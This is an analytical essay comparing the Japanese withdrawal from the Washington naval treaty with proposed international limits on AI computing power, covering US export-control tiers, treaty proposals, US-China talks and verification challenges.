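Every explanation can account for 1934, so the earlier dates are the most useful for choosing between them. Oh's central objection to Ward and Mukherjee is that years of restraint followed the clearest humiliations, in 1919 and 1924. He accepts that the 1924 Act caused outrage, which Mukherjee documents among journalists, scholars and a member of parliament, but argues that it did not change the government's decisions. Mukherjee also points to the navy's investment in better ships and in classes the treaty did not limit, but Oh considers this a sensible response to having fewer battleships.

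Ward can reasonably reply that his theory does not require a government to react immediately to an insult. Evidence of blocked status can accumulate for years without much effect, then become useful to hardliners when moderates are in trouble for other reasons. Katō Kanji used the Immigration Act this way, blaming it on diplomacy he considered timid for having accepted the 60 percent ratio. Ward writes that a widespread belief in blocked status emerged in Japan only after a series of crises over race and immigration.

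A delay is harder for Mukherjee to explain. If a state responds rationally to how open and fair an institution is, it should not need ten years to notice a change. He can answer that the Act only began a long and costly process, as his chapter suggests, but that answer depends on domestic politics, which his theory leaves out.

The reply about delay also makes Ward's argument harder to test. If a break ten years later counts as confirmation, it is hard to know what would count against him. He would need evidence that earlier insults helped to change minds in the early 1930s, beyond giving committed opponents of the treaty something to quote. The existing evidence is mixed. Katō Kanji had opposed the ratio since 1921, the navy judged in its own 1928 study that relations with the United States had greatly improved, and crowds cheered the London delegates in 1930.

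Oh's theory fits the dates best, partly because he designed it to explain them. The depression alone cannot explain the direction of Japanese policy, since Britain and the United States suffered it too and wanted to keep the naval limits. Resentment of rank was not enough either, since France disliked its ranking and did not leave. The depression seems to have weakened Japan's moderates at a time when the navy had a long-standing demand and the public could easily see the ratio as an insult. This combination explains the evidence better than any one of the five accounts. How much each part mattered is much less certain, because the depression, the conquest of Manchuria and the start of American rebuilding all came within about four years.

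### Matsudaira, Roosevelt and the "smoke screen"

Matsudaira and Roosevelt disagreed about this question in November 1934, in an indirect exchange that Oh quotes. Norman Davis, the chief American delegate in London, had blamed a misunderstanding for Japanese hostility to the ratio, but Matsudaira blamed the Immigration Act. Roosevelt replied to Davis that the constant references to the Act were "nothing more or less than a smoke screen", whether they came from Japanese militarists or ambassadors.

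Roosevelt had some reason for suspicion. *Japan's Naval Policy* (The Dominion, September 1934) reported systematic efforts to mobilise Japanese opinion in favour of parity, and said the government wanted to be able to blame others if the talks failed. On 25 October the State Department reached a similar conclusion from the publicity Japan was giving its case.

Davis was also sceptical of the prestige argument. On 31 October he told the Japanese that Americans found it hard to see why a smaller navy should injure a country's standing, since the American army was smaller than Japan's. The comparison misses part of the Japanese complaint, because the United States had chosen to keep a small army and no treaty ranked that army below Japan's.

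A person can also resent an insult and make use of it. Katō Kanji told a friend privately in 1930 that prestige was the real issue, and he also asked for telegrams that would arouse the public. The appeal could work only if many people resented the insult. By 13 December 1934 the American embassy in Tokyo was reporting that the Japanese public was determined to have naval equality at any cost. Militarists may have encouraged that feeling for their own purposes, but this does not show that the feeling was insincere.

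According to Hull's summary, the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, deliberately took a firmer line with Matsudaira to learn the "true motives" behind Japan's demand for parity. By 8 November the British had offered their face-saving preamble about equal rights, with the fleets kept at existing levels. If Japan wanted only recognition, this might have satisfied it.

Japan refused the offer, but its refusal is hard to interpret because either security or rank could explain it. A navy worried about security would have rejected a preamble because it added no ships. A government that cared about rank could have rejected it too, because everyone would still have seen the unequal numbers. Two weeks earlier, Matsudaira had called any promise to stay below a common maximum "a disguised continuance of the ratio system".

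The United States could have learned more about whether resentment of the Act was the main cause of hostility to the ratio by changing the immigration law and leaving the ratio alone. If it was, the hostility should then have declined. Americans discussed changing the law several times. *Consideration of possibility of revising restrictions on Japanese immigration* (1933) records the State Department's discussions, and the Foreign Policy Association suggested a quota for Japanese immigrants in 1934. Time's *California's Open Door* quoted a story from that spring by the United Press correspondent Frederick Kuh, who reported a belief that Japan would not seek to change its ratio if the Americans revised the ban. This was only a rumour, and Congress did not give Japan a quota until 1952.

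The political scientist Kanti Bajpai raised the same difficulty about Ward's work in the round table with Wohlforth and colleagues. States often seek the same weapons and territory for security as they do for prestige, so their behaviour alone may not reveal the motive. Ward replied that he looks at turning points and asks how a particular decision came about, rather than trying to measure how much each motive contributed.

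For the naval treaty, this means looking at people who changed sides. Matsudaira, who had negotiated the compromise of 1930, is a weaker example than he seems because he was an ambassador under instructions. On 27 November he told Davis that his orders were to keep the talks from breaking down, and Davis thought he still hoped for an agreement. His remarks about the Immigration Act are therefore better evidence of what he thought might persuade the Americans than of why the navy wanted parity.

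### Would parity have kept Japan in the treaty?

The five explanations lead to different guesses about what would have happened if Britain and the United States had granted Japan parity in 1922 or 1930.

Ward's theory gives the strongest reason to think an early concession might have helped. Parity would have deprived hardliners of their clearest proof that the West would never accept Japan as an equal, though they could still have pointed to the insults of the Immigration Act and the League's judgment on Manchuria. Mukherjee's theory also suggests that parity would have strengthened Japanese support for the naval system. But he argues that the Act turned the Japanese against a system they had considered acceptable in 1922, and it could have turned them against an equal treaty too.

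Oh's account implies that parity would have made little difference before 1930, when Japan's leaders were willing to accept less. After the depression, the public might still have rejected the treaty as part of a failed programme, but parity would have made it harder to attack as humiliating.

Japan would have had good strategic reason to keep an equal treaty, since it would have held a much richer rival to Japan's own limit. But the limit on individual ships would still have ruled out the 64,000-ton *Yamato* class. The naval staff would have found an equal treaty less attractive if it cut every navy to Japan's level, since the dismissals of officers would still have gone ahead. Equality at the American level would have let the staff demand a larger fleet from parliament, with another 210,000 tons of capital ships in 1922, or about 159,000 more tons of auxiliary ships in 1930 than the London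 treaty allowed.

Neither concession was likely. The Americans would not accept even 70 percent in 1922, and the Japanese government did not ask for parity at either conference. More realistically, Hughes could have conceded 70 percent at Washington, which would have given Japan 52,500 more tons. This would have met the demand that both naval factions shared and made it harder for Katō Kanji to win support. The settlement still might not have lasted, since in 1930 Japan obtained almost exactly 70 percent in auxiliary ships overall and the navy rebelled over the lower figure for heavy cruisers.

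Granting Japan parity in 1922 might have done Britain and the United States little harm at first, because Japan could not afford to build up to the American limit. Italy's experience suggests a risk, however, because it gained equality with France on paper and then spent years trying to achieve it in practice.

Japan did not try to do the same after 1936. Grew reported that the navy minister told party representatives on 15 December 1936 that his new building programme did not aim at numerical parity. The minister promised a fleet suited to Japan's circumstances at the lowest possible cost. He had reason to sound modest because he was defending his budget, but Japan never built the fifteen battleships that equality at the old American ceiling would have allowed.

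## Which limits on AI computing power would rank states?

The Washington treaty's fleet totals ranked its members, but its limit on the size of each battleship was the same for all of them. Many proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would cap compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and these caps differ in the same way. Some set one ceiling for everyone, which leaves the order of states almost unmentioned, while others give different countries different amounts, which can rank them as openly as the treaty did.

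### Why compute?

Companies train an AI model by running calculations on thousands of specialised chips, sometimes for months. The size of a training run, or its training compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses, and larger runs have usually produced more capable models. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's guide *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports for the Commerce Department, has treated training compute as "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance.

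Compute is also easier to find than the other ingredients of AI, since a government can hope to count chips but not ideas. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, propose a treaty to halt progress towards AI far smarter than people. They point out that the chips are expensive, that the most advanced developers need thousands of them, and that the supply chain is concentrated.

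An AI system's ability also depends on its algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as algorithms improve, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had taken about 8 × 10^25 at the start. A fixed ceiling therefore becomes looser each year unless governments lower it or also restrict research.

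### Four designs for two countries

Suppose country A owns 70 units of AI chips and country B owns 30, so B has 43 percent of A's compute. Either could use all its chips for one training run. Their governments could limit themselves in at least four ways.

An agreement could limit every training run to the same size, say 10 units for three months, and let both countries keep all their chips. A's largest run would shrink from 70 units to 10 and B's from 30 to 10, so the leader would lose more, and the two would have equal status under the agreement. But A could still carry out seven such runs at once, compared with B's three, and would have more than twice as many chips for running finished models. A limit of 40 units would restrict only A until B bought more chips.

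A freeze stops both countries from adding computing power, but neither has to scrap any. If A has 70 units and B has 30, the agreement need not mention a ratio, although anyone can calculate that B has 43 percent as much as A. What each country gives up depends on what it expected to build. If A was heading for 100 units and B for 60, each gives up 30, but B also loses its chance to rise to 60 percent of A's compute. The governments would have to decide whether chips on order count as existing, much as Hughes had to decide about half-built battleships. If A had 30 units on order and B had 5, counting them would lower B to 35 percent of A's compute.

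At Washington, the five powers agreed on shares of a total tonnage. Two states, A with 70 units of computing power and B with 30, might similarly agree on a total of 80, divided five to three. A would scrap 20 units and B would keep its 30, which would then be 60 percent of A's 50. If they split the 80 units equally, A would scrap 30 and B could add 10.

A tiered limit is a cap that depends on which group a country belongs to. Country A, with 70 units of computing power, might be in the top group and have no limit, while country B, with 30 units, is in a lower group and can own only 20. B would have to give up 10 units, leaving it with 29 percent as much computing power as A. If A later doubled its stock to 140 units, that figure would fall to 14 percent.

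| Design | A's chips | B's chips | What A gives up | What B gives up | B as a share of A | Rank in the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 10 units on each run | No limit | No limit | Runs above 10 units | Runs above 10 units | 43% at first | Equal |
| Freeze | 70 | 30 | Growth | Growth | 43% | Unstated, but easy to work out |
| Total of 80, shared 5:3 | 50 | 30 | 20 units and growth | Growth | 60% | B is second, by a stated amount |
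| Tiers, with a cap of 20 on B | No limit | 20 | Nothing | 10 units and growth | 29%, then less as A grows | B is in a lower group |

In this example, the 5:3 division gives B the most compute relative to A and also states B's inferiority most precisely. If B's government cared only about the balance of power, it should prefer that division to a ceiling on training runs. If it cared mainly about rank, it might prefer the ceiling, although A would keep all 70 units. B's gain in relative compute depends on the ratio, since a 7:3 division would leave B where it started, but any unequal division would put its lower rank in writing.

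### The American tiers of January 2025

The United States has already designed a tiered system. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence, with exceptions, to export advanced AI chips to any country, and officials had to judge applications by the destination and the location of the buyer's headquarters. The table is based on the regulation's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

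| Group | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No national cap, approval expected |
| Middle | Every country outside the other two groups | Approval expected up to 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, and refusal above it |
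| Bottom | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Refusal expected |

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much calculation a chip can do, adjusted for the precision of the numbers it handles. The cap was equivalent to 50,000 of the advanced chips of the time, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government that aligned its export controls, energy and technology security with American policy could double its cap to 100,000 chips.

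BIS counted only chips licensed from 2025 onwards, so chips a country already had did not count towards its cap. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that the bureau set no caps for the years after 2027 because security needs, world politics and the industry were all changing. A government in the middle group therefore knew its rank only until 2027.

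Countries could buy more chips than their caps allowed because some purchases did not count towards the national total. A customer could buy about 1,700 chips a year this way without a licence, so thirty such customers could together buy 51,000 in one year, more than their country's basic cap for three years. A company in the middle group that met strict security rules could also apply to buy up to 320,000 chips over two years outside the national cap. That was more than six times as many as the country's other buyers could have under licence.

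Other rules kept most of the compute in the top group. A trusted company from a top-group country could build data centres abroad in bulk, but according to Gibson Dunn, the company had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI compute within the group and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. BIS set its limits for approved companies in the middle group about twelve months, or one generation of technology, behind the cluster of chips it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models. These limits therefore ranked countries by how far they lagged in time, rather than by relative size as the Washington ratio ranked fleets.

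The official test for the top group was whether a government could stop chips and models from reaching China and other embargoed countries, not how important the country was in general. As a result, India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same basic cap as Malta, with about half a million. The regulation also divided the European Union. Ten members were in the top group, and most of the others, including Poland, were in the middle one. Gibson Dunn's list of the bottom group includes Cyprus.

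America's allies and partners protested about the regulation's effects, as did the chip industry, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, recommended that any replacement keep some form of tiers but treat India, Israel and Poland better. Promoting those three would have dealt with the most obvious complaints about placement, but it would have kept the ranking and left the middle group with fewer prominent members.

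No other government had agreed to the Framework. The United States could impose it because the regulation covered chips made abroad with American technology or software, which included most advanced chips. Unlike the Washington treaty, the Framework set no ceiling on the United States, so the main drawbacks for the Americans were lost sales and annoyed allies. A government in the middle group had no vote on its placement and no treaty to leave. It could offer assurances in the hope of a higher cap, look for other suppliers, or try to make its own chips.

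### The rules in force in late 2026

The tiers were never fully tested. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the regulation and would write a replacement. The government did not formally repeal most of the regulation until 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the new rule.

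The November 2026 rule still treats countries differently. Morrison Foerster explains that it restores licence requirements for countries on older American control lists, including China, and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS saw a risk that chips would be diverted. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries.

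It also limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the site will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That is about 760 chips by the White House's conversion for the 2025 caps. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large Chinese customer's computing among them.

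A Malaysian or Brazilian official can object to needing a licence but can no longer compare their country's allowance with another's. The ranking is now less visible, but not necessarily milder. Under the 2025 caps, a buyer in the middle group could expect approval up to a published amount. Now approval depends more on how officials treat each application.

### A treaty with one ceiling

Scher and colleagues propose a very different arrangement, in which the limits on AI training would be the same everywhere:

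- Nobody could carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, an advanced chip made by the American company Nvidia, outside monitored sites. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is deliberately low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in training and that gpt-oss-120B, an American one, used about 5 × 10^24. Both countries would therefore have to stop training models that use as much computation as these did. The American Framework of 2025 controlled the export of trained models only from 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling.

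The proposal also bans research that could bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. Without the ban, better algorithms would soon let developers do more with a permitted training run. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

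None of these limits ranks the United States and China against each other. If a Chinese laboratory and an American one both plan runs of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, both must cancel them. These limits resemble the treaty's limit on the size of a battleship more than its limits on the size of each fleet.

### Who would hold authority and stay ahead?

Equal limits on training would not give every country an equal say. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing Executive Council, and they could later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues want few members so that the council can quickly change the agreement, including its thresholds, after it takes effect. Britain, France and Japan would start outside the council that could tighten or relax their limits, although the Framework of 2025 had placed them in the same group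 as the United States.

States that refused to join would be in an even weaker position. Members would stop selling them AI chips and the equipment to make them, and could impose economic sanctions. If a country kept working towards superintelligence, members could take stronger measures to disrupt that work. The proposal therefore makes China and the United States equals partly by placing both above everyone else. If the Chinese government is worried about status, this could be one of the proposal's main attractions.

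There are reasonable arguments for such a council, but they justify giving the United States and China a leading role in an emergency more easily than a permanent right to decide whom to admit. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so no agreement could work without both countries. A council of 150 governments might also react too slowly if developers found a way around the limits.

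The effect on today's leaders is harder to judge. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead through larger training runs, but the plan lets people keep using existing models. If American companies owned the best models when the agreement began, they could keep running them, while a Chinese company could not legally train a rival above the ceiling. Unless members shared their models, an equal ceiling might preserve a lead for as long as the agreement lasted.

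The country with more chips would keep another advantage. The plan brings large groups of chips under monitoring but does not destroy them or give each country the same number. Chips can run finished models as well as train new ones, so a country with three times as many chips could run roughly three times as many AI systems. In the example of countries A and B, this advantage is the gap between 70 units and 30, which remains when both obey the same limit on training.

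### How far behind is China?

The gap between American and Chinese AI depends heavily on whether one compares models or chips. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that the best Chinese model available for download was about three months behind the best American models open to the public. In October the research group Epoch AI had put the corresponding gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Neither figure includes unreleased American models, so the full gap is probably larger.

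The gap in compute is much wider. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the consultancy Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, compares all the AI compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, and projects how the two would compare under two American policies. The table shows the Chinese share as percentages, converted from the report's multiples.

| American policy | China as a share of the US, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
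|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers | 14% | 20% | 33% |
| Enforce strict controls on renting, smuggling and chip sales | 8% | 6% | 20% |

These are projections, and Rhodium Group expects actual policy to fall between the two. They suggest that a freeze on existing compute in 2027 would leave China with between a twelfth and a seventh of the American stock, far less than Japan's three-fifths. If China waited until 2030, that fraction could rise to a third or fall to about a seventeenth. A Chinese government confident in its chipmakers would therefore have good reason to refuse an early freeze, and the United States would have reason to want one if it feared those chipmakers.

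An agreement of this kind would also make China look much further behind than its products do. People in China can use a Chinese model and find it a few months behind American ones, but they would read in the treaty that their country was entitled to a seventh of America's computing power.

### Would China accept second place?

Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (6 October 2026) that China will reject any agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently second. They therefore think the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a deal that restrains both sides.

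A country that is behind might accept a temporary pause if it expected to compete again later, or an equal ceiling that let it catch up. It has much less reason to sign an agreement that makes its disadvantage permanent. A freeze or an unequal division of compute therefore looks difficult to negotiate, and a country that is behind might be reluctant to accept even Scher and colleagues' equal ceiling if American companies kept better models.

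The threat might make a mutual agreement more attractive to Chinese leaders than continued restrictions, much as the prospect of an American building programme helped persuade Katō Tomosaburō to accept one in 1921. But it could also convince them that the United States wanted to hold their country back, and so make them try harder to produce chips at home. Rhodium Group reports that Beijing is already trying to do without American chips to encourage self-reliance, even though this leaves Chinese companies with less compute now.

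Chinese statements give some support to the claim that rank matters. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. Like the common upper limit that Japan requested in 1934, equal rights need not mean equal amounts. It is unclear whether China would accept an equal ceiling, since a government could use the same principle to support one or to reject all limits until it had caught up.

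More recently, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). The warning probably reflects a view that Chinese negotiators have to take seriously, even though the account is not part of the foreign ministry. Thorbecke recommends keeping safety talks separate from the wider economic contest. That would be difficult with compute, because a safety agreement would limit the same chips that the United States already restricts for economic and military reasons.

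### The talks of September and November 2026

Official talks between the United States and China have not covered each country's share of computing power. The two governments held no official talks on AI safety for about two years before agreeing to resume them. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judged on 22 September that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping might cooperate on the most dangerous risks. Axios reported that after the two presidents met that month, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

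The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Thorbecke wrote the following month in a column, *The AI arms race has a new front*. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

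Promises such as keeping humans in control do not rank the two countries, since both can honor them without comparing their stocks of chips. They are also much easier to make than a promise to stop a training run. Meanwhile, the United States changed the balance of compute on its own by issuing new restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies only days before Trump left for Shenzhen. China faced an American limit on its compute while the two sides were still discussing general principles, which can't have helped dispel Yuyuan Tantian's suspicion.

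### Limits on companies

Several recent proposals apply to companies rather than states. By October 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three leading American developers, had all called for slower progress at the frontier. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that safety work needed time to keep up with AI's growing abilities. He followed it with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

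OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would limit how capable models become. The Next Web reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested laboratories agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, as the measure. A company with few chips and clever researchers could reach the limit as surely as one with many chips.

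An equal limit on every company can favour the country with more large companies. Suppose each company may use 10 units of compute. If country A has five companies large enough to use their full allowance and country B has two, those companies may use 50 units in A and 20 in B. By contrast, a purely American law would favour China, because it would slow American companies and leave Chinese ones free to catch up.

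That second possibility links limits on companies to competition between states. Rhodium Group argues that if self-improving AI is as dangerous as Anthropic says, the United States can safely slow its own companies only if it slows China too. On this view, the United States would hold all its companies to the same limit and also tighten controls on China's access to chips, without China's agreement.

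In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a different order. He thinks making superintelligence safe would require many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near long enough to provide them. He would have the United States pause AI research first, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown by both countries. He would resume development and try to slow China down only if China seemed determined to race regardless. His plan risks part of the American lead before China has promised anything. The alternative protects the lead, but China would have to negotiate while American controls were already holding it in second place.

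## How far does the naval case carry over to computing power?

The treaty could rank five navies for almost fifteen years because battleships were easy to count, slow to build and slow to go out of date. Compute is about as easy to measure as tonnage, but its value changes much faster and private companies own most of it. A ratio based on chip counts might match the countries' actual ranking for only a year or two, although the lower-ranked country could resent it for much longer.

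### How well does each measure strength?

Tonnage was a fairly good guide to the strength of a battle fleet because the leading navies built similar ships. It worked less well for ships of different ages, which is why Britain got extra tonnage at first, and it failed for cruisers at Geneva. Compute has similar limits. Two training runs by the same company in the same month are easy to compare by size, but companies with different methods can get very different results from the same number of operations. Chinese companies have a small fraction of American compute, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Chinese researchers have been very inventive with it. That helps explain how Chinese models can be only months behind.

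Naval designers could also predict a ship's speed, armour and guns before construction began. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they limit the number of operations instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), makes the same choice and calls compute an indirect proxy for risk. Memory and the connections between chips also affect what a data centre can train, but the paper leaves them out of its main limit to keep it simple.

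Perplexity, the measure OpenAI has suggested for limits on companies, would capture some improvements that compute does not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who prefers perplexity because so much recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so using it is a little like weighing a battleship before its guns are fitted.

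### What can other governments see?

A naval attaché could count battleships but could not measure their tonnage. Even counting data centres gets harder as they get smaller. Scher and colleagues think a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think that fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

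Inspectors who find the chips still can't tell what they are being used for, since the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuous physical access at first. Secure devices that could report a chip's activity remotely might take another two to five years to develop.

Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that inspections of this kind also expose secrets. His example is the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection. The naval powers avoided this problem in 1922 because they could check the most important limit from outside.

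### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

If algorithms keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, the work the same chips can do triples each year. Suppose countries A and B have agreed to divide 80 units of computing power five to three. A's algorithms improve at that rate. B has fewer chips, so it concentrates on efficiency, and its algorithms improve fourfold each year. The table converts each country's permitted chips into the number it would have needed at the start to do the same work.

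| Years after signing | A, with 50 units | B, with 30 units | B as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 1 | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| 2 | 450 | 480 | 107% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 1,920 | 142% |

B overtakes A in less than two years without adding a chip or breaking a rule, while still ranking second under the treaty. The fourfold rate is invented, and in practice methods spread between countries. If they spread completely, B would stay at 60 percent of A's capability, but after two years both countries could do nine times as much with the same chips. That would preserve the ranking but defeat a cap meant for safety.

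Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

A fixed cap also becomes harder to enforce over time. Scher and colleagues leave groups of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, partly because a group that small would take about two years to reach the proposed limit on training compute. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about twelve weeks. To prevent this, governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring smaller groups of chips, or restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose.

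Developers could also put more effort into whatever the cap left out, as navies did with cruisers. Scher and colleagues try to close one such gap by limiting further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling for new ones. The Washington treaty's limit on rebuilding old battleships had a similar purpose.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a post by Ivanov dated 30 November 2026, offers some evidence of how much progress might continue under a limit. It compares downloadable models whose first stage of training had reached the same perplexity. Among these, later models improved about 52 percent as fast as the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the result holds more widely, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, especially if a cap pushed companies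 to put more effort into the later stages of training. A cap on compute might slow progress even less, because it would also leave room for better methods in the first stage.

### Fifteen years of battleships and one year of AI

The *Nagato* and *Mutsu* were Japan's most powerful battleships when it signed the treaty in 1922, and they still were when the treaty expired at the end of 1936, partly because the treaty stopped new construction. Even without the treaty, navies expected a battleship to serve for about twenty years.

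AI models go out of date much faster than warships. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours.

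At that rate, time horizons would grow tenfold in a year and about a hundredfold during the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. Over the treaty's whole life they would double about fifty times, which is too many for the calculation to mean anything. Growing compute contributes to the trend, so a cap should slow it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different methods of analysis, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

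The negotiators in 1922 could reasonably agree on replacement dates for individual ships up to 1942, but nobody could write a similar timetable for AI models today. A compute treaty would need someone with the power to change its limits often, and each change could reopen the question of how countries rank.

### How AI writers use the treaty

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, uses the treaty as a warning in *AI Dialogue with China* (2026). By its account, Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without restriction, while the other powers had planned their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognised. The institute concludes that the treaty favoured the side willing to leave.

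The dates do not support this account. Japan gave open notice of withdrawal in December 1934, remained bound by the treaty until the end of 1936, and began building the *Yamato* in November 1937. Its notice also ended the treaty for all five powers, so the United States was free to exceed its tonnage limit from the same day as Japan.

The complaint is partly true, because Britain, France and the United States kept to 35,000 tons per battleship for seven or eight months after Japan had begun a ship of nearly twice that size. But they had accepted that limit in a new treaty, signed after Japan walked out, and the treaty had a clause that let them exceed it. Leaving also did not help Japan for long, because American shipyards soon outbuilt Japan's.

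The R Street Institute says such treaties fail because they are hard to check and countries lose little by breaking them. Battleships were easy to check, so this explanation better fits the Institute's other example, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, after which the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme. A hidden AI project would resemble that programme more than Japan's departure from the naval treaty.

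The institute also argues that AI has no equivalent of tonnage, because you can't tell how capable a model is by counting its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This is only partly convincing, since most proposals would count chips or operations instead. Its point about research is stronger, because a permitted research programme can look just like a forbidden one, and a compute cap may not work for long unless governments restrict research too. The institute recommends crisis channels and voluntary norms, with no binding limits.

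Scher and colleagues treat the treaty as a useful precedent. They cite its list of named ships to scrap as evidence that states can accept a limit below what they already have. They also borrow its use of inventories. Under their draft, countries would have 120 days to register every group of chips above the sixteen-H100 limit, with its location and, where possible, serial numbers. Countries would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues do not borrow the ratio, and they caution that a precedent can show that a measure is feasible but not that it will work.

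The navies destroyed the ships named on the Washington treaty's list, so a country that left the treaty needed years to build new ones. A register of chips would not remove the chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country that left would still have its chips and could begin a forbidden training run almost at once. They acknowledge this danger. Dismantling the chips and the industry that makes them might give other countries a decade or more to react, but they think a plan that keeps existing AI available is a better trade-off.

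Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how such an agreement should end. He compares the naval treaty with agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets conditions that, once met, would show its purpose had been achieved and end the agreement. Most of their exit terms cover states that want to leave before then.

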